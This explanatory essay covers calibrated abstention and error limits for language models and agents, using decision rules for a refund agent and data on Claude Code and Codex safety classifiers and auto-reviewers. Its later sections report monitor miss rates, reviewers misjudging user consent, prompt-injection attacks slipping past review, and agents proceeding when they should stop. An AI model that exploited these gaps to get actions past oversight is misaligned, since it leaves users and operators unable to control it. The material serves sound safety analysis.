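They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 30,000 questions, half in mathematics and half requiring facts from several documents, and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 percent. A model trained with ERT still showed almost no change. Because the first model did respond to the stated target, ERT's failure does not show that one model can't serve several targets.

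### Why the trained model still misses its target

The trained model's answers were 81 percent accurate, so its error rate was almost twice the 10 percent allowed by the prompt. Its accuracy should have been well above 90 percent, because the reward makes 90 percent the lowest confidence at which to answer, not the average. The model must therefore have answered many questions that it should have declined.

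The results also varied widely between subjects, which the average does not show. On GSM8K, the model met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, it knew fewer than 5 percent of the answers, and its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. The ten targets averaged only 45 percent, so the model was nearly always wrong when it answered.

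A larger version with 30 billion parameters did better. Its average shortfall was only 0.1 percentage points when He and colleagues pooled all the questions, but it was still 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified alone. A company that relied on the pooled result would be badly misled if its customers mostly asked about obscure facts.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a rule applied outside the model. They used RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence along with each answer, and discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the target. The table pools results from all questions. The score adds 1 − p points for a correct answer and subtracts p points for a wrong one, averaged over the ten targets.

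| | Average shortfall from target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, RLEC | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 4 billion parameters, RLCR with outside rule | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLEC | 0.1 points | 0.261 |
| 30 billion parameters, RLCR with outside rule | 2.5 points | 0.236 |

RLEC comes closer to the target at both model sizes but scores higher only at the larger one. When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar, so they were about equally good at telling safe questions from doubtful ones. They differed mostly in how many questions they declined at a given target. An operator could correct much of that difference by using checked answers to set the outside threshold, instead of assuming the stated confidence is accurate.

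Such a correction is limited because the RLCR model gave its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 would accept the same answers. RLEC allowed finer control. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range above any target used in training.

### Agents that should stop

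An agent has to detect during a task that it should stop, which is harder than declining a question. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version that the model should complete and one where it should stop. The best model passed only 59.5 percent of the pairs. In 16 pairs, at least 16 models completed the first version, but at most one stopped in the second.

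Success on one task in a pair didn't carry over to the other. For 15 of the 17 models, success on the task that called for action was associated with slightly more failures on the paired task, where a detail should have stopped the model from acting. The average correlation was only −0.10, and the effect was statistically significant for just six models. One possible explanation is that a model's general readiness to act on a certain kind of task often influences its decision more than that detail does.

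Liu and colleagues scored whether agents stopped when they should, so their results don't show how an agent would respond to a stated cost. The results do suggest a weakness in external rules that rely on the agent's confidence. An agent that overlooks the reason to stop will probably also be confident that it should go ahead, so a confidence threshold would allow the action.

### Prompt, training or outside rule

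The cutoff works best in a rule outside the model, provided that the operator can hold back an answer or a tool call until the rule has checked it. The rule applies the same cutoff every time, and the operator can change it as soon as costs change. Testing cutoffs also takes fewer runs. Once the refund shop has recorded the agent's decisions and stated confidence on 1,000 checked requests, it can calculate the error rate at every possible cutoff. To test ten thresholds in the prompt, it would have to run the agent ten times, because each prompt may produce different decisions.

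A prompt is still useful for telling the agent to look for problems that a confidence score may not reflect, such as a missing receipt or an unclear instruction. If the shop has no usable confidence score, it can also put a threshold in the prompt, but it should treat the number as a setting to test. It could run the agent with stated thresholds of 80, 90 and 95 percent, count the errors on checked requests and apply the same statistical tests as for any other cutoff. Those tests don't assume that the agent follows the stated threshold. The shop would have to repeat them whenever it reworded the prompt or changed the model, and it might find that no setting met its target.

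Training is most useful for improving the confidence estimates used by an abstention rule outside the model. Training with one fixed penalty builds in the developer's cost ratio, which may not suit a shop that loses 100 dollars on an error or a hospital that misses a tumour. RLEC avoids this by letting each user state a target, but a user who needs a particular error rate still has to measure the model's actual error rate at that target.

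## How can an agent use costs and error limits together?

A shop may know what an ordinary wrong refund costs but not what it loses when a refund goes to a thief. It can then state a cost for ordinary wrong refunds and set a limit on the rate of refunds to thieves.

Let s(x) be the probability that acting on case x causes a severe error, and let ε be the largest share of requests on which the shop will accept one. The shop wants to

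minimise 𝔼[c(x)r(x)L + (1 − c(x))D], subject to 𝔼[c(x)s(x)] ≤ ε,

where c(x) is again 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it defers. As with a target error rate, a Lagrange multiplier μ puts a price on the limit, in this case a charge in dollars for each severe error. Acting then costs r(x)L + μs(x) on average and deferring costs D, so the agent should act when

r(x)L + μs(x) < D.

Suppose a request has a 2 percent risk of error, including a 0.05 percent chance of a severe one. If an error costs 100 dollars (L) and deferring costs 5 dollars (D), the expected cost of acting is 2 dollars, so the agent settles the request. If μ adds a charge of 10,000 dollars for a severe error, the expected cost of acting rises by 5 dollars to 7, so the agent defers. L must leave out the extra harm of severe errors, or the rule will count that harm twice.

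The combined rule is useful only if some errors are more likely than others to be severe. If s(x) were always the same fraction of r(x), the rule would just be a lower cutoff on r(x). Drug trials have this problem because they usually have one threshold. Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026) explain in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* that even a company that derives its threshold from benefits and risks, as the FDA's draft guidance allows, must keep the resulting error rates at levels agreed in advance with the regulator. They point out that this amounts to calibrating the threshold to an error limit.

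Lamaakal and colleagues' system also combines costs with a limit. It minimises prediction losses plus the cost of interventions while keeping to a target error rate. But that target covers all errors, and if the error rate exceeds it, the system stops acting on safe and dangerous cases alike.

### The price of a limit

To find μ, the shop starts at zero and raises it until the agent meets the limit. Suppose 8 percent of refund requests ask for payment to a new bank account, and one error in 40 on those requests is severe. Errors on other requests are never severe. Risks run evenly from 0 to 0.20 in both groups. At a cutoff of t for new-account requests, the share of all requests that end in a severe error is

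0.08 × 5t × t/2 × 1/40 = 0.005t².

The cost rule alone uses a cutoff of 0.05, which gives 12.5 severe errors per million requests.

| Severe errors allowed per million requests | Cutoff for new accounts | Price μ (dollars) | Extra cost per million requests (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 or more | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 2,300 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 10,100 | 25,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 40,700 | 41,500 |
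| 0 | 0 | No finite price | 50,000 |

If the shop allows 20 severe errors per million, the cost rule already meets the limit, so μ is zero and the agent behaves as if there were no limit. The extra cost in the last column includes only clerk time and ordinary errors.

A limit of one per million avoids 11.5 severe errors for 25,700 dollars, or about 2,200 dollars each on average. Avoiding one more at that point costs 10,100 dollars, and the shop should compare this price, not the average, with the harm of a severe error. If a typical theft costs 50,000 dollars, the limit is too lenient.

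Few customers could say whether "at most one severe error per million" is strict enough. If the shop also publishes the price this limit implies for a severe error, a customer who lost 50,000 dollars can object that the agent counts such a loss as about a fifth of that amount. The shop has to recalculate the price when the mix of requests changes. If new-account requests doubled to 16 percent of the total, the same limit would imply a price of 16,000 dollars.

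### Separate limits and capped deferrals

An agent can also sort actions into severity classes and give each class its own costs and error limit. Within class k, the agent acts when r(x) is below D/(Lₖ + μₖ), where μₖ is zero if the cost rule already meets that class's limit. The agent must be able to recognise an action's class before it acts, and each class needs a cost and enough checked decisions to test the limit.

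The price of each limit, meaning the amount it adds to the cost of an error, shows whether the limits make sense together. Suppose a wrong small refund costs 50 dollars and a wrong large one costs 400. The shop allows errors on 1 percent of small requests and a stricter 0.1 percent of large ones. The cost rule alone gives error rates of 2.5 percent for small refunds and 0.04 percent for large ones, so it already meets the limit for large refunds. Only the small-refund limit binds, and it makes the shop more cautious about the less costly errors by adding 29 dollars to the cost of each one.

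The designer can also combine the cost rule with a cap on deferrals, which requires knowing how many cases the reviewers can handle. If the cap binds, it adds a price ν to each deferral, and the agent acts when r(x)L + μs(x) is below D + ν. Suppose the clerk can take only half of the refund requests, and the shop still allows one severe error per million. The agent then settles ordinary requests with a risk of up to 0.107, which makes ν about 5.75 dollars. μ rises from 10,100 to about 26,400 dollars because avoiding a severe error now uses scarce clerk time.

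The two limits can also be incompatible. To stay within one severe error per million, the agent must defer at least 7.4 percent of all requests, nearly all of those for new accounts. If the clerk can take only 5 percent, no threshold meets both limits, and the shop must make some customers wait or refuse their requests.

### One confidence score for two kinds of error

The combined rule needs estimates of both r(x) and s(x), and a single confidence score may not provide both. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, examined a similar problem with five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but hardly distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

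Wagner trained one classifier to detect unanswerable questions from the model's confidence and another to detect them from its internal activity. The classifier using confidence had an area under the ROC curve between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The one using internal activity scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Much of the difference may come from the test itself, because a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87.

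Wagner then set separate limits for the two errors. A model could answer at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions and at most 50 percent of the questions it would get wrong, with 90 percent confidence that it met both limits. Like a type I error rate, these percentages are shares of each kind of question, not of the answers given. The test set contained 16 questions that Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly. With a single threshold on confidence that met both limits, the model answered 5 of them. With separate thresholds for confidence and answerability, it answered 12, and with one threshold on a trained combination of the two scores, it answered 13.

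The results for the other models are less clear. The single confidence threshold met both limits on three of the five models, though with little coverage, and the pair of thresholds met them on only two. Wagner writes that the pair was the only policy to meet both limits on the largest model, but in the detailed results a threshold on answerability alone met them too. All of these coverage figures come from 8 to 17 questions per model.

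The trained combination is closest to the combined rule because a low risk of one error can make up for a higher risk of the other. A pair of thresholds rejects a question that fails either one, however well it does on the other. Wagner argues that only the pair can certify each error rate separately, but the detailed results also list both bounds for the trained combination. The advantage of the pair therefore seems to be that the operator can see which threshold caused a refusal.

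Wagner repeated part of the experiment with real questions from the online forum Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions. On these questions, the classifiers based on internal activity reached only 0.69 to 0.73. For four of the five models, a threshold could keep the model from answering more than 15 percent of the false-premise questions, but those models then answered only 9 to 25 percent of the sound questions.

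Telling a model to watch for false assumptions did not remove the need for a second score. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74 percent of the questions with false premises but also to 57 percent of the sound ones. When the classifier decided which questions got the instruction, the rates fell to 42 and 14 percent.

### When coding agents need approval

Programming agents already sort their actions by severity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. A language-model classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules. The rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage, disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company.

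The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length about any action it flagged. If it still blocks the action, Claude Code normally looks for a safer way to do the task. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A needless block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption, which makes D much smaller than the cost of a person's attention.

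OpenAI's agent Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can use. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* (2026), a second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits and can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) lists four risk levels: low-risk and medium-risk actions may proceed, high-risk ones need the user's authorisation, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. An early version used a single threshold, approving an action only if its risk score was below 80, according to the software change *Add guardian approval MVP*.

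An agent's estimate of r(x) should account for whether the user authorised the action. Deleting a database is correct if the user asked for the deletion and an error if the user wanted to keep it, even though the data are gone in both cases.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex rarely needs a person under auto-review. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

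Both companies have published error rates from their own tests. The tests used different actions, so the table can't rank the products.

| Reviewer | Needless blocks | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier, quick stage only | 8.5% of harmless actions | 6.6% of 52 real cases |
| Claude Code classifier, both stages | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of actions users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

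The two rows for Claude Code imply a limit on the cost ratio. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage prevents about 81,000 needless blocks per million actions but lets through about 104 more dangerous actions. Adding it makes sense only if a missed dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. Anthropic doesn't report the share of actions that are dangerous, so a user can't work out the limit for real traffic. The 17 percent miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 percent.

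Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's safety tests reports some rates by type of action for computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on asking for confirmation before financial transactions, 0.99 before high-risk messages and 0.93 in general. These scores don't show how often it asked unnecessarily.

### The person who always clicks "approve"

A request for approval protects the user only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have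 been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

If a reviewer stops only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, deferring avoids only that share of the expected loss, r(x)L. Deferring is then worthwhile only when r(x)L exceeds D/0.136, or about 7.4 times the cost of deferral, D. With a reviewer who stops 89 percent, r(x)L has to exceed only about 1.1 times D.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A designer who lowers the cutoff to be safe creates more requests, and can therefore end up with more dangerous actions approved. D should include the loss in effectiveness that each needless request causes for later, necessary ones.

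### Severe errors that are hard to predict

The combined rule relies on s(x), which is hardest to estimate where it matters most because severe errors are rare. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous situations to test their reviewer, so they use synthetic ones. Synthetic cases can show what share of dangerous actions a reviewer misses, but not how often such actions occur. The refund shop would need about 3 million requests without a severe error to certify a limit of one per million at 95 percent confidence, which would take 250 years at 1,000 requests a month.

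The combined rule can still help if the estimates are wrong, as long as they identify the right cases. Suppose the shop estimates that one in 40 errors on new-account requests is severe, but the true figure is one in four. The agent then causes 10 severe errors per million requests instead of the permitted one. The cost rule alone would cause 125, so the combined rule still prevents over 90% of them. The combined rule prevents none if the thieves use a kind of request that the shop considers harmless. In that case, only a ban or a cap on total refunds would limit the loss.

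Severity may also be easier to recognise than the objection suggests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's history, but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some code, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history. This error about consent made the shop's equivalent of s(x) too low for those actions, and more data about disasters wouldn't have corrected it.

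### Who decides what counts as severe?

A designer can meet a limit on severe errors by defining fewer errors as severe. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 99.3 percent of synthetic attacks with hidden instructions for Codex to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. According to a footnote, the figure falls to 90.2 percent when the test includes other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, so the share of missed attacks rises from 0.7 to 9.8 percent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, often in the researchers' judgement too. That may be right, but the company that built Auto-review also decided which attacks were serious.

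Customers can set some of these limits themselves. Companies that use Codex can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and the company's rules override those of individual employees. Claude Code's users can change which actions the classifier blocks and add to a list of actions it should never approve. This is reasonable when the customer bears the loss, but less so when the agent can damage somebody else's systems. In that case, the people who would be harmed should have a say in the limits.

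Any fixed cutoff for severe losses also treats similar losses very differently. If the shop counts losses of 1,000 dollars or more as severe, the combined rule adds 10,100 dollars to the cost of a 1,000-dollar error and nothing to the cost of a 999-dollar one. To avoid this jump, the shop can limit the average amount per request by which losses exceed 1,000 dollars, instead of the number of severe errors. The added cost then grows with each dollar above 1,000, much as CVaR accounts for the size of the worst losses. This requires estimating how large those losses are, which counting severe errors does not.

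### When the limits leave nothing to do

Each additional limit can reduce coverage, and so can the test that certifies the limit. In Wagner's experiment, no policy passed both limits on the model with 3 billion parameters. Every policy had accepted one of 28 unanswerable questions, which put the upper bound at 16 percent, just above the 15 percent limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports that separate limits for groups of questions led at least one model to abstain on all of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The method also sets no separate threshold for groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples, and a rare, severe class could easily be that small.

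How many requests an agent can still settle under an error limit depends on whether it can tell dangerous cases from ordinary ones. With a limit of one severe error per million, the refund agent settles 23.6 percent of all requests, compared with 25 percent under the cost rule alone. Banning it from settling new-account requests would cost the shop only five cents a request on average. But if the agent couldn't see which requests involved a new account, it would have to apply the lower cutoff of 0.014 to all of them. Coverage would fall to 7 percent, and the price of a severe error would rise to about 127,000 dollars.
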